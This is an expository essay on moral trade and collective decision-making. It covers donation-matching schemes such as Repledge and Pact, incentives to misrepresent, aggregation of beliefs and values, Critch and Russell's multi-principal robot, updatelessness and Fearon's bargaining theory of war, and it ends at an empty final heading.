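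Repledge's design largely solves the problem of factual trust. A payment company would put a hold on each donor's card, and donors could not withdraw their pledges. After a fund drive of one or two weeks, the company would charge the cards, and Repledge would publish the totals so that people could check the matching.

The law was a bigger obstacle at first. The founders asked the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign money, whether the plan was legal. One draft reply, the FEC's *AO 2012-08* (2012), would have rejected it on the ground that a corporation may not help people contribute to candidates. The commissioners split 3–3 on every draft, so Repledge got no answer. Zolt (2015) asked again in *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request*, saying the company would not go ahead without a favourable opinion. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) then allowed the plan,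 partly because Repledge would treat both candidates identically and fix the matching rule in advance.

Others have since tried the same idea. Neyman (2021), in *Status update*, reports on Pact, a platform he was developing with two other students. *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations* describes DuelGood, which applies the idea to advocacy groups. If one person pledges \$100 to Planned Parenthood, which supports abortion rights, and another pledges \$100 to Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian group, DuelGood sends the \$200 to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

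### A donor who was never going to give to the campaign

Matching services can make sure donors pay what they pledged, but they can't tell what the donors would have done otherwise. Suppose that, unlike in the table, Christopher cares more about Oxfam than about guns. He values \$1,000 for Oxfam at 1 and \$1,000 for either side of the gun debate at plus or minus 0.5, so he would have given to Oxfam anyway. Rebecca's values are unchanged.

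If Christopher is honest, he gives to Oxfam and Rebecca gives to gun rights. His utility is 0.5 and hers is 1.3. If he pretends that he was going to support gun control, she agrees to a deal in which they both give to Oxfam. His utility rises to 2, although his own donation is the same. Rebecca believes the deal has raised her utility from 0 to 0.6, but her utility has fallen from 1.3. She would have refused if she had known her real disagreement point.

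Rebecca might still take part if pretenders are rare. If a fraction $q$ of the people she could be matched with are pretending, refusing is worth $1.3q$ to her on average, so she should join only if $q$ is below about 46%. If she valued \$1,000 for Oxfam at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the limit would be about 18%. The people who care least about the shared charity therefore have the most reason to leave. If they left, a larger share of the remaining users would be people who would have given to charity anyway. A comment in *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a discussion of another such platform, also raises the concern that insincere pledges give the other side a reason to stay away.

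A donor who wants her money to go to charity but pretends to support her own side's campaign risks funding the campaign, because if her side raises more money, the surplus goes there. A reader of Neyman's post found that she can avoid this by pledging to the opponent. Suppose Democrats have pledged \$1,000 and Republicans \$700, and a left-leaning donor wants to give \$100 to charity. If she gives it directly, charities get \$1,500 and the Democrat gets \$300. If she pledges it to the Republican, it cancels another \$100 of Democratic money, so charities get \$1,600 and the Democrat gets \$200. She will pledge to the Republican if she values \$100 for charity more than \$100 for her own party.

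Neyman replied that always sending half of every pledge to the chosen candidate would mostly solve the problem. Of the donor's \$100, \$50 would go to the Republican, and the other \$50 would move \$50 of Democratic money to charity. Charities would get \$100 more, the same as if she had given to them directly, but her own party would be worse off, so she would have no reason to pledge to the Republican. But the rule also halves the amount that honest donors can redirect, and it doesn't stop Christopher. If he and Rebecca each sent \$500 to their declared side and \$500 to Oxfam, he would get 1, still more than 0.5.

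Neyman thought a smaller fixed share, such as 5%, might be a better compromise. With that share, the donor who pledges \$100 to the Republican still raises \$90 more for charities than she would by giving directly. The rule would therefore deter mainly people who dislike giving any money to the other side.

### Starting something in order to be paid to stop

Moral trade can also change what people do before anyone makes a deal. Ord mentions someone who thinks animals don't matter morally and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Someone else might only claim to eat meat. Either way, the buyer pays a person who would not have eaten meat without the prospect of payment, but the one who really starts also harms animals in the meantime.

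Suppose Victoria offers strangers \$500 a year to give up meat. If three of every four people who accept are vegetarians who started eating meat just to qualify, she pays \$2,000 a year for each person whose diet she improves. She also causes the other three to eat meat they would not have eaten.

Claiming extreme views can be especially profitable if donors can negotiate the exchange rate. Ord suggests a market where donors could, for example, offer to cancel each dollar of their own against 80 cents on the other side. Suppose gun control supporters fear one hard-line gun rights group so much that they would give up \$2 of their own donations to stop \$1 from reaching it. A moderate gun owner who pledges \$1,000 to that group could then cancel \$2,000 of the supporters' donations, twice as much as he could by pledging to a group he actually prefers. A fixed rate of one to one removes this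 advantage. Ord recommends starting with such a rate because it is simple, and Neyman thought a market rate would do more harm than good. But a fixed rate also rules out some honest trades between groups that use money with different efficiency.

Ord compares these incentives to insurance, which makes people less careful. He doubts that the incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed made things worse. But this depends on buyers noticing the harm, and Victoria, who sees four people give up meat, may never learn that three of them had only just started eating it.

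### Deposits, records and repeated deals

Rebecca and Christopher can discourage cheating by repeating their deal every year and showing each other their receipts. With the values in the table, cheating raises a person's utility from 0.6 to 1.3 for one year. If the other side then ends the arrangement for good, the cheater loses 0.6 in every later year. Keeping the deal is better as long as the chance that it continues for another year is at least 54%.

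They could also each put a deposit in escrow and lose it if they cheat. Cheating is worth 0.7 to Rebecca, the same as \$700 for her campaign. If receipts make discovery certain, a deposit of about \$700 is enough. If only one cheat in ten is caught, as might happen with a promise about diet, the deposit has to be about \$7,000.

No deposit can enforce a vote swap, because the secret ballot prevents anyone from discovering that a voter broke the deal. A deposit might also weaken the swap's legal protection, since the Ninth Circuit protected honest swaps made "without money changing hands".

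None of these measures would expose Christopher when he pretends to support gun control, because he keeps every promise he makes. Repeating the deal for years makes it even harder to say what he would have done without it. Ord therefore suggests that people who worry about counterfactual trust keep their deals short, perhaps a year, and trade with friends or people known for their honesty. A reader of Neyman's post similarly suggested asking relatives who disagree about politics to donate together.

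Public records could help strangers check that they are dealing with real donors. American campaigns have to report the names of people who give more than \$200 in an election cycle, so a matching service could accept only people who gave to the same party before the service existed. That would exclude most pretenders and people who start donating just to have something to cancel. It would also exclude honest new donors, and it might still admit some past donors who had already decided to stop giving.

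### Why few people have taken part

Ord estimates that pairs of opposed causes in the United States receive hundreds of millions to billions of dollars a year. The schemes people have tried are tiny in comparison, and mistrust between opponents is only one possible reason.

The law clearly hindered the vote swaps of 2000. Voteswap2000.com attracted more than 5,000 people in four days, even though they were told that they couldn't check on their partners, but it closed because its owners feared prosecution. The law also delayed Repledge from 2012 to 2015.

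Pact's difficulties had more to do with getting anyone's attention. The team emailed about 2,000 campaign donors. About 12% opened the message, and only five people answered the survey. Three were interested in using the platform, but only one of the three wanted to hear when it began accepting donations. The team had calculated that it needed one such person for every 400 emails, or five in all. People who ignore an unexpected email may never have thought about whether to trust the other side. The campaign consultants the team asked worried more that donors would suspect the platform itself of stealing their money, and they recommended finding prominent backers from both parties.

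Such backers may be hard to find, because campaign staff benefit directly from political donations. Ordinary people may be more open to the idea. In a working paper, Pelc (2025) found that people were willing to make moral trades even on very divisive issues, though their willingness varied with their religiosity and style of moral reasoning. The design of the exchange also mattered.

A matching service needs willing people on both sides, but all five people who answered Pact's survey were Democrats. If Democrats pledged \$10,000 and Republicans pledged nothing, the whole \$10,000 would go to the Democratic campaign and none to charity.

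## A joint plan for agents who hold different beliefs

Rebecca and Christopher's trade could suit them both even if each thought their own campaign used money better. Sometimes, though, a disagreement about facts is the only reason people agree on a plan. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have arranged a duel at dawn. Either can still back down, which is worth 0 to both. Each man values winning at 1 and losing, which is fatal, at −5.

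A man who gives himself a chance $p$ of winning expects $p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$ from the duel, so he wants to fight if he puts his chance above five sixths. Suppose each man puts his own chance at 90%. Each then expects 0.4, so both would rather fight than go home. But their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins. If the men shared a belief about who would win, their expected utilities would also sum to −4, so at least one would back down.

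This is a problem for joint utility maximisation. The unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem requires a compromise to rank the duel above going home, because both men do. But a compromise that gives their utilities equal weight ranks the duel below going home, regardless of how well each man is assumed to shoot.

### Why no shared belief will do

Unequal weights don't help much. Suppose the compromise gives the men's utilities weights of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and gives the first man a chance $q$ of winning. It favours the duel only if

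$$\lambda_1(6q-5) > \lambda_2(6q-1)$$

If $q$ is 0.5, no positive weights satisfy this. If the compromise uses the first man's figure of 0.9, his utility must have more than 11 times the weight of the second man's.

Suppose the men can choose among weapons, some of which make losing worse than −5. Each man, 90% confident of winning, would accept any weapon for which losing is better than −9. When losing is only just better than −9, any compromise probability strictly between 10% and 90% makes fighting worse in expectation than not fighting for both men, so the joint plan rejects the duel however their utilities are weighted. If the compromise probability must stay within the range of the men's own beliefs, a joint plan can approve every duel both men want only by using one man's probability exactly and giving the other man's utility no weight.

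In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind. They considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from its members' values. If such a procedure adopts any belief that everyone shares and always leads to Pareto optimal choices, one member's beliefs dictate the group's.

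Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, obtained similar results for a single group whose members' beliefs and values are fixed. He assumed that the group and its members all follow Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, so each has a utility function and subjective probabilities. If nobody's beliefs, or nobody's utilities, are a mixture of the other members', respecting unanimous preferences leads to some form of dictatorship. If the group must also adopt any member's preference when nobody else objects, usually no group ranking is possible. The exceptions include groups whose members have identical beliefs or identical utilities.

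### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most writers on the problem would rather drop the unanimity condition than let the group's choices be inconsistent. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives an independent reason to drop the condition.

Mongin imagines a poor country with an old way of life and a fast-modernising neighbour across the river. Some people in the poor country want a bridge because they expect goods and people from the neighbour to end the old ways. The others love the old ways and want the bridge because they think their country is too small to attract the neighbour's businesses, so the bridge will only make life a little easier. An international organisation has offered to pay for it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He argues that the organisation should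 not treat their agreement as a case for building the bridge. An outsider who wants to defer to the people's judgement has to consider their reasons, and can't endorse all of those reasons at once.

If Alice thinks rain is likely and Bob thinks it unlikely, and they want opposite outcomes, both will favour a plan that delivers Alice's outcome if it rains and Bob's if it doesn't. Mongin shows that, in Savage's theory, infinitely many such agreements are available to any two people who assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

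Mongin also applies the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old ways and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, and sentimentalists feel the reverse. Each group cares most about the effect it likes, so both want the bridge. Mongin thinks their agreement carries no weight here either. This goes too far for a theory of compromise, because it would also count against the agreement between Victoria and Paul, who each accepted a small sacrifice for something they cared about more. Neither of them had to be wrong to agree, but at least one of the duellists is fighting because of a mistake, since they can't both have a 90% chance of winning.

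Some economists respond that the group should respect unanimous preferences only between final outcomes, where no uncertainty remains. The group then combines its members' utilities and applies a probability of its own. Mongin replies that this doesn't explain where the group's probability should come from. Other critics add that no outcome is final, since even the survivor of a duel faces an uncertain future.

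### Counting agreement only where the odds are agreed

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the unanimity condition but apply it only to options whose outcomes everyone assigns the same probabilities, such as a bet on a coin that everyone considers fair. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs. The theorem allows zero or negative weights, but stronger conditions rule them out.

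With equal weights, the duellists' compromise puts each man's chance of winning at 50%. At those odds the duel is worth −2 to each, so the joint plan is for both to go home. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement to duel is not a reason for society to approve of it; they don't claim that the duel is wrong.

The drawback is that the group can overrule a preference all its members share. In an example by Howard Raiffa, every expert on a panel prefers option A, but the panel's average utilities and average probabilities favour option B. Raiffa thought the panel should choose B. Such a conflict can arise only when people disagree about both facts and values. If they all have the same utility function and each expects to gain from a plan, the plan also has an expected gain under their average probabilities.

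*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes another weakness, complementary ignorance, in which people agree about the odds only because each is missing different information. Mongin's paper has an example with an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both draw white. Each is then asked how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Each knows this is true only if the other also drew white, so each answers 10%. They agree on the odds, so the restricted condition applies and the group must adopt their figure. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. The restricted condition therefore seems safe only after people have shared what they know.

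### Telling a bet from a shared risk

A group may also want to approve some plans even though its members disagree about the odds. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two such plans.

In the first example, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than \$100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with \$1.33. If they agreed on the probability, they could not both expect to gain.

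In the second example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would net \$10 million if it succeeds and lose the \$1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but can't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he would put up the money for half the profit, since he still expects to gain \$0.8 million. Their disagreement doesn't matter here, because both would want the deal at either probability.

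A change passes their test, called no-betting Pareto dominance, if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs and there is some single probability at which they would all still prefer it. The start-up passes, but the oil bet and the duel fail. Rebecca and Christopher's trade also passes, because they would have liked it even more if they had agreed that both campaigns were equally effective.

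The paper also proves that a suitable probability exists exactly when, for every choice of weights, the change raises the weighted sum of utilities in at least one possible state of the world. With equal weights, the duel lowers the sum by 4 whichever man wins, so it fails this test whatever the men believe. A regulator who knows roughly how cautious two banks ought to be, but can't observe their beliefs, could ask them to name one probability at which a proposed deal would benefit them both.

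The test identifies some changes as improvements but doesn't rank every pair of options, so a country that has to choose one energy policy for everybody still needs another way to decide. Cancelling bets people have already made also doesn't count as an improvement, because by their own beliefs they would lose by cancelling.

Its verdict can depend on possibilities that nobody takes seriously. In one example from the paper, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income, which they could invest in a joint project.

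| State of the world | Abigail gets | Bart gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. The project passes the test because each would expect 7/3 if the three states were equally likely. Without state 3, which both consider impossible, the project would be a pure bet and would fail the test.

A rival criterion by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoids this by using only probabilities that lie between the parties' own. But Gilboa and colleagues point out that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and perhaps all of them are.

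Later papers consider people who don't have precise probabilities. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a different condition, by Danan and colleagues, for people who each hold a set of possible probabilities. This condition requires the group to respect a unanimous preference if everyone has the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. The duellists want opposite outcomes, so it doesn't require the group to approve of their duel. Under this condition, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and any probabilities the group uses must be a weighted average of theirs.

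### Weights that follow the evidence

All these conditions let a group ignore some of its members' agreements. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) instead ask what plan the members would choose if each judged it by their own beliefs. The plan is for a machine or institution that acts for several parties and observes events as it goes.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake entirely to Alice and a green cake entirely to Bob, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$.

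A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't carry out this plan. If the weights add up to 1, the robot gives the whole cake to whoever has a weight above two thirds, and splits it if neither does, whatever the cake's colour. Even when the weights produce a tie, it can only choose between splitting the cake and giving it to the same person every time.

To find out how the weights must change, start with whole plans. If the parties can also choose between plans by lottery, every Pareto optimal plan maximises

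$$w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B]$$

for some starting weights, where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are expectations by Alice's and Bob's own beliefs. Each expectation is an average over the things the robot might observe. If $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to an observation $o$, the sum equals

$$\sum_o \Bigl( w_A P_A(o)\,E_A[u_A \mid o] + w_B P_B(o)\,E_B[u_B \mid o] \Bigr)$$

The robot can respond differently to each observation, so it maximises each term separately. After seeing $o$, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to $o$, so Alice's utility gets the weight $w_A P_A(o)$ and Bob's gets $w_B P_B(o)$. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor and their ratio would stay fixed, as in an ordinary weighted sum.

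Suppose the robot serves a new cake every day, the starting weights are equal, and Alice and Bob keep making the same predictions. After one red cake, the ratio of the weights is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. After two, it is 0.81 to 0.01, or 81 to 1. How much this changes the division depends on how quickly Alice's and Bob's returns diminish.

| Cakes seen so far | Alice's weight to Bob's | Division if half a cake is worth 20 | Division if half a cake is worth 28 |
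|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | Split | Split |
| Red | 9 to 1 | All to Alice | Split |
| Red, red | 81 to 1 | All to Alice | All to Alice |
| Red, green | 1 to 1 | Split | Split |

The robot acts as if it were unsure whether it lived in Alice's world, where only her utility matters, or in Bob's, and it updates on evidence in the usual way. If Bob had said a red cake was impossible, seeing one would permanently reduce the weight on his utility to zero.

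Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a simple environment. One referee summarised the main result as the agent maximising the utility of whoever has the most accurate beliefs. That overstates the result, because the agent can still split the cake when the weights are 9 to 1. An experiment like this can show what shifting weights do in practice, but not whether people should agree to them.

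### A fair bet or a defect

The case for shifting weights is that nobody has to impose them. According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier paper on the same result, parties who refuse them miss improvements they would all have accepted when choosing the plan. Critch and Russell add that parties who find a shared system more attractive are less likely to build separate ones. Their example is two nations that might otherwise race to develop powerful military AI.

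But the plan that Alice and Bob both like is a pure bet. It produces 30 units of utility in total whatever the cake's colour, whereas splitting the cake produces 40. No shared probability would make both of them prefer the bet, so it fails the no-betting test. The reasoning that favours this plan also recommends the duel, because with equal starting weights, the men's expected utilities sum to 0.8 when each is calculated from his own beliefs.

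The dispute is partly about what probabilities are. On one view, probabilities only describe a person's choices, and a difference in probabilities is no more a mistake than a difference in tastes. Gilboa and colleagues show that the oil bet is mathematically the same as a trade between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas. They still think the two cases differ, because people revise their probabilities when they learn something, ask experts for better ones and criticise each other's as unreasonable. Few people would treat a taste for apples this way.

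Critch and Russell make the strong assumption that the parties already know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people can knowingly continue to disagree only if they started from different prior beliefs. If Alice and Bob do take each other's opinions seriously, they may become too unsure to want the bet. At 60% confidence, the bet is worth only 18 to each, and both would rather split the cake.

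If both bettors remain confident, an outsider who blocks the bet makes them both worse off by their own estimates, and it is hard to see whom the outsider would be acting for. The objection is stronger when an institution bets for people who have never considered the odds. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending a person's right to bet on their own beliefs, but not a pension fund's right to bet its members' money this way.

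When weights shift, a person's factual errors can also reduce how much their interests count. A group can learn from evidence without this effect. Suppose it uses the average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs, as in the 2004 theorem, and updates that average after each cake. Alice's beliefs still gain influence relative to Bob's at the same rate, 9 to 1 and then 81 to 1, but the weights on their utilities stay equal and the robot keeps splitting the cake.

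Over a long period, even a modest disagreement can have extreme effects. Suppose Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks it has a 50% chance, and 600 of the first 1,000 are red. The ratio of their weights is then $1.2^{600} \times 0.8^{400}$, or about 560 million to 1. Bob was only slightly wrong, and his wishes now count for almost nothing. (*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that a person who combines several outlooks in this way might experience the shift as "finding an answer" to a moral question.)

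The parties also have reason to hide their beliefs, much as the buyer and seller of the painting hid their values. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a budget and have logarithmic utility, so each receives a share equal to their share of the total weight. Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. If Alice reports her real belief, she gets 90% of the budget after red and 10% after green. If she claims to be only 63% sure, she gets 86% after red and 29% after green. By her own beliefs, the honest report is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 72% of the budget, and the false one as much as a guaranteed 77%. Seeming less sure gets her better odds, as it would in a bet. Critch and Russell rule this out by assuming that everyone knows everyone's beliefs. They suggest that future work could look at giving parties better weights in return for sharing information.

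They also note that the benefits depend on the parties being willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing under the plan but would get 20 if he could persuade the robot's owners to split the cake after all.

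## Agreements made before and after one party learns more

Bob went without cake because he had bet on its colour against someone with different beliefs. People who agree about the odds can end up in the same position if they make a deal before learning something that affects it. Unlike a difference in prior beliefs, which discussion may never settle, unequal information disappears once people share what they know. The trouble depends on when people learn things and whether they have reason to tell each other the truth.

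### The cake machine

Oesterheld imagines a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Suppose both flavours are equally likely. Alice values a unit of strawberry cake at 2 and a unit of vanilla at 1, and Bob values them the other way round. Tomorrow they will learn the flavour, and each will press one of two buttons. The first button sends a unit of cake to the person who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other person.

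| Agreement | Alice's utility if strawberry | Alice's utility if vanilla | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each helps the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights, fixed today | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Bob's expected utilities are the same as Alice's. If they simply help each other, both get a fifth more cake. They do even better if they agree today to maximise the sum of their utilities, weighted equally. Whoever likes the flavour more then gets all the cake, with one unit coming from their own button and 1.2 from the other person's.

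If the machine turns out to make vanilla, Alice gets 0 under this agreement and would have had 1 alone, so she would now like to change the weights. If her utility counted twice as much as Bob's, for example, maximising the weighted sum would mean that each helps the other, and she would get 1.2. But if both expect to change the weights like this, today's agreement is worth only 1.8 to each of them.

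They also have to sign before either knows the flavour. Suppose Alice might secretly find it out tonight, in which case she will sign only if it is strawberry. Once Bob is fairly sure that she knows, he has to treat her willingness to sign as evidence that he will get nothing, so he refuses. Two people with different priors could both sign, because each would think the other was eager by mistake. The simpler deal, in which each helps the other, still works after Alice learns the flavour because it benefits both of them whatever the flavour is.

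### A forecast that does harm

An early agreement can also protect people from risk. Suppose Alice's farm will produce 16 tonnes of corn in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, Bob's will do the opposite, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the corn they end up with, so each has an expected utility of 3 alone. If they agree to pool their harvests and split them equally, each gets 10 tonnes whatever the weather, for a utility of about 3.16.

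Now suppose that a forecaster announces a wet year before the farmers have signed. Alice is then sure of her 16 tonnes and has no reason to share them. The chance of hearing a forecast adds no corn, but it deprives both farmers of their insurance. Since 9 tonnes for certain is also worth 3, each would have paid the forecaster up to a tonne to keep quiet until they had signed.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reached this conclusion for markets in which people can trade but can't change what they produce. Risk-averse traders would pay a well-informed outsider not to reveal the future until they have traded. Economists now call the harm from such early news the Hirshleifer effect. The news does no such harm after everyone has traded, and it can be useful if it arrives in time to change production. If the forecast let each farmer grow an extra tonne, the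 farmers would be slightly better off with the forecast and no pool than with the pool and no forecast.

A single trader still gains by learning the news first. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone has claims to 200 units of corn under one outcome and 80 under another. Someone who secretly learns that the first outcome will happen can sell their claims to the 80 units, which are about to become worthless, and end up with about 333 units instead of 200. This gain comes entirely from the other traders. People may therefore spend money to learn news early even when the group as a whole would pay to avoid hearing it.

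The farmers' pool removes risk, while the cake agreement adds risk in return for a higher average. Both work only if people sign before they know whether they will gain or lose, as with the broker's entry fee in the sale of the painting.

### Acting as if one did not yet know

If Alice and Bob sign a binding contract today, a court can hold Alice to it tomorrow. Oesterheld's agents can't communicate, so they can't sign a contract, but he recommends that they keep to the first day's weights anyway. This is an application of updatelessness, which means following the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its position, even after it learns that the policy brings a loss.

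Lukas Gloor discusses this proposal in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In his example, two brothers share a pizza, and one is much hungrier than the other. Before knowing which of them would be hungrier, both would have agreed to give that brother more. An updateless brother who turns out to be less hungry therefore takes the smaller share, although he never promised to.

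Gloor doubts that this can work for a compromise between agents with different values, partly because it has no clear starting point. The starting point could be the moment when a person first understood the argument for updatelessness, or a hypothetical state before they knew anything. The choice can affect whether someone should keep an agreement. Suppose strawberry and vanilla are equally likely on Monday, news on Tuesday raises the chance of vanilla to 80%, and the machine arrives on Wednesday. On Monday, the equal-weights agreement is worth 2.2 to Alice. On Tuesday it is worth 0.88, less than the 1.2 she can expect alone. Under updatelessness, she should keep the deal she would have made earlier, but it is unclear which day to use.

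His other objection is that people who expect to lose won't join. Even someone who has thought little about the question probably has a rough idea of whether their values would do well. In the cake example, a slight suspicion does no damage, since both still prefer the equal-weights agreement to simply helping each other as long as the chance of strawberry is between 37.5% and 62.5%. But Gloor is writing about agents who can't sign anything and who rely on others reasoning as they do. If Alice commits because she expects to win, she has no reason to think that Bob, who expects to lose, will commit too. Gloor also wonders whether people could follow through once they knew they had lost. (He warns that this part of his post is probably confused in places.)

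Oesterheld expects the problem to be small for cooperation across a very large universe, because nobody is likely to learn enough about such a universe to change the weights much. He considers any information that would change them potentially harmful, and suggests persuading people to become updateless before they come across it. The farmers pay the forecaster to keep quiet for the same reason.

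### A range of settlements that both sides prefer to war

The farmers and cake owners are no worse off than before if their deal falls through, but states that fail to agree may fight a war that destroys part of what they were arguing over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders would ever fight, since they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses of war.

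In his example, two states are dividing \$100. Either can start a war, which costs each side \$20 and gives the winner the full \$100. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ dollars to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than \$30 to war.

More generally, let $x$ be state A's share of whatever is in dispute, $p$ its chance of winning a war, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the two sides' costs as fractions of the total. A prefers a settlement to war if $x > p - c_A$. B prefers it if $1 - x > 1 - p - c_B$, which is the same as $x < p + c_B$. Both prefer every settlement in the range

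$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

A change in the balance of power moves this range, just as it moved the disagreement point for the deep ecologists and animal welfarists, but doesn't change its width. The width is always the sum of the two sides' costs of war, and because war is costly for both, the range is never empty.

Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling. Leaders who dislike risk have an even wider range of acceptable settlements, because a settlement also spares them the uncertainty of war. Fearon also assumes that the parties can divide what they are arguing about. France and Prussia could hardly divide the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts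 they might otherwise have fought over. He therefore doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars.

### Strength, resolve and bluffing

The range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. If war would cost each state \$20 and each is certain that it would win the \$100, each expects \$80 from war, and no split can satisfy both. They can settle as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%.

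Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must come from private information, such as secret plans or weapons. But then each leader should realise that the other may know something important, and both could gain by sharing what they know. A theory of war has to explain why they don't.

The explanation is that each side also wants a good deal. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning and fighting would cost it \$20, but it doesn't know what fighting would cost B. A resolute B would lose \$10 by fighting, so it expects \$40 from war and will let A have up to \$60. A reluctant B would lose \$40, so it expects only \$10 and will let A have up to \$90. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights.

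A could demand \$60 and be sure of getting it. But if A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is reluctant, a demand of \$90 is worth $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 30 = 66$ on average, so A takes the gamble. This creates a 40% chance of a war that both sides would have paid to avoid. The seller of the painting took the same kind of risk when she exaggerated how much it was worth to her.

Letting B say whether it is reluctant or resolute doesn't help. A reluctant B would claim to be resolute, because it would keep \$40 instead of \$10 if A believed it. A knows this, so it ignores what B says. Fearon proves that, in any equilibrium where A doesn't choose its demand at random, announcements that don't themselves affect either side's payoff leave the risk of war unchanged.

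He finds the same pattern in July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor was hiding how firmly he backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore have seen no need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

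A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on them. These signals are informative only if a less determined state would be afraid to send them, usually because they might lead to war. They can also make it harder to back down, so Fearon concludes that they don't remove the risk of war and may increase it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

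States can also go to war when they know everything about each other. Suppose two states have \$100 to divide this year and another \$100 next year. State A has a 20% chance of winning a war this year, but both states know that this will rise to 80% next year. A war costs each side \$20, and the winner takes everything from then on.

If B attacks now, it expects $0.8 \times 200 - 20 = 140$. If it waits, war will be worth nothing to it next year, so A can demand all of that year's \$100. Even if A gives B all of this year's money, B gets only \$100 from peace, so it attacks. A deal that gave B \$75 a year would leave B with \$150 and A with \$50, instead of the \$20 A expects from war. Both would prefer this deal to war, but A would have no reason to keep to it next year.

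Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B has no fear of being attacked later. It fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger. In his full model, the dispute continues indefinitely, and a dollar next year is worth $\delta$ times as much as a dollar today. If A's chance of winning rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$ after the first year and stays there, B attacks when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

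where $c_B$ is now B's cost of war as a multiple of everything at stake in one year. With $\delta = 0.9$, the whole dispute is worth ten years' stakes. If a war costs B two years' stakes, or a fifth of the total, a rise in A's chance from 50% to 58% is enough to make B attack. When Rebecca and Christopher repeated their donation deal every year, caring about the future helped them keep it. Here it makes war more likely, because B has more to lose from its future weakness and A has only one year in which to compensate it.

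A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time and war costs each side \$20, each state expects \$55 from a surprise attack, and no split of \$100 gives both that much. Repeating the game doesn't help either, because the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate. Fearon thinks this advantage usually leaves some settlements that both sides would keep, but fewer of them, which makes bluffing more dangerous.

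### Testing the theory

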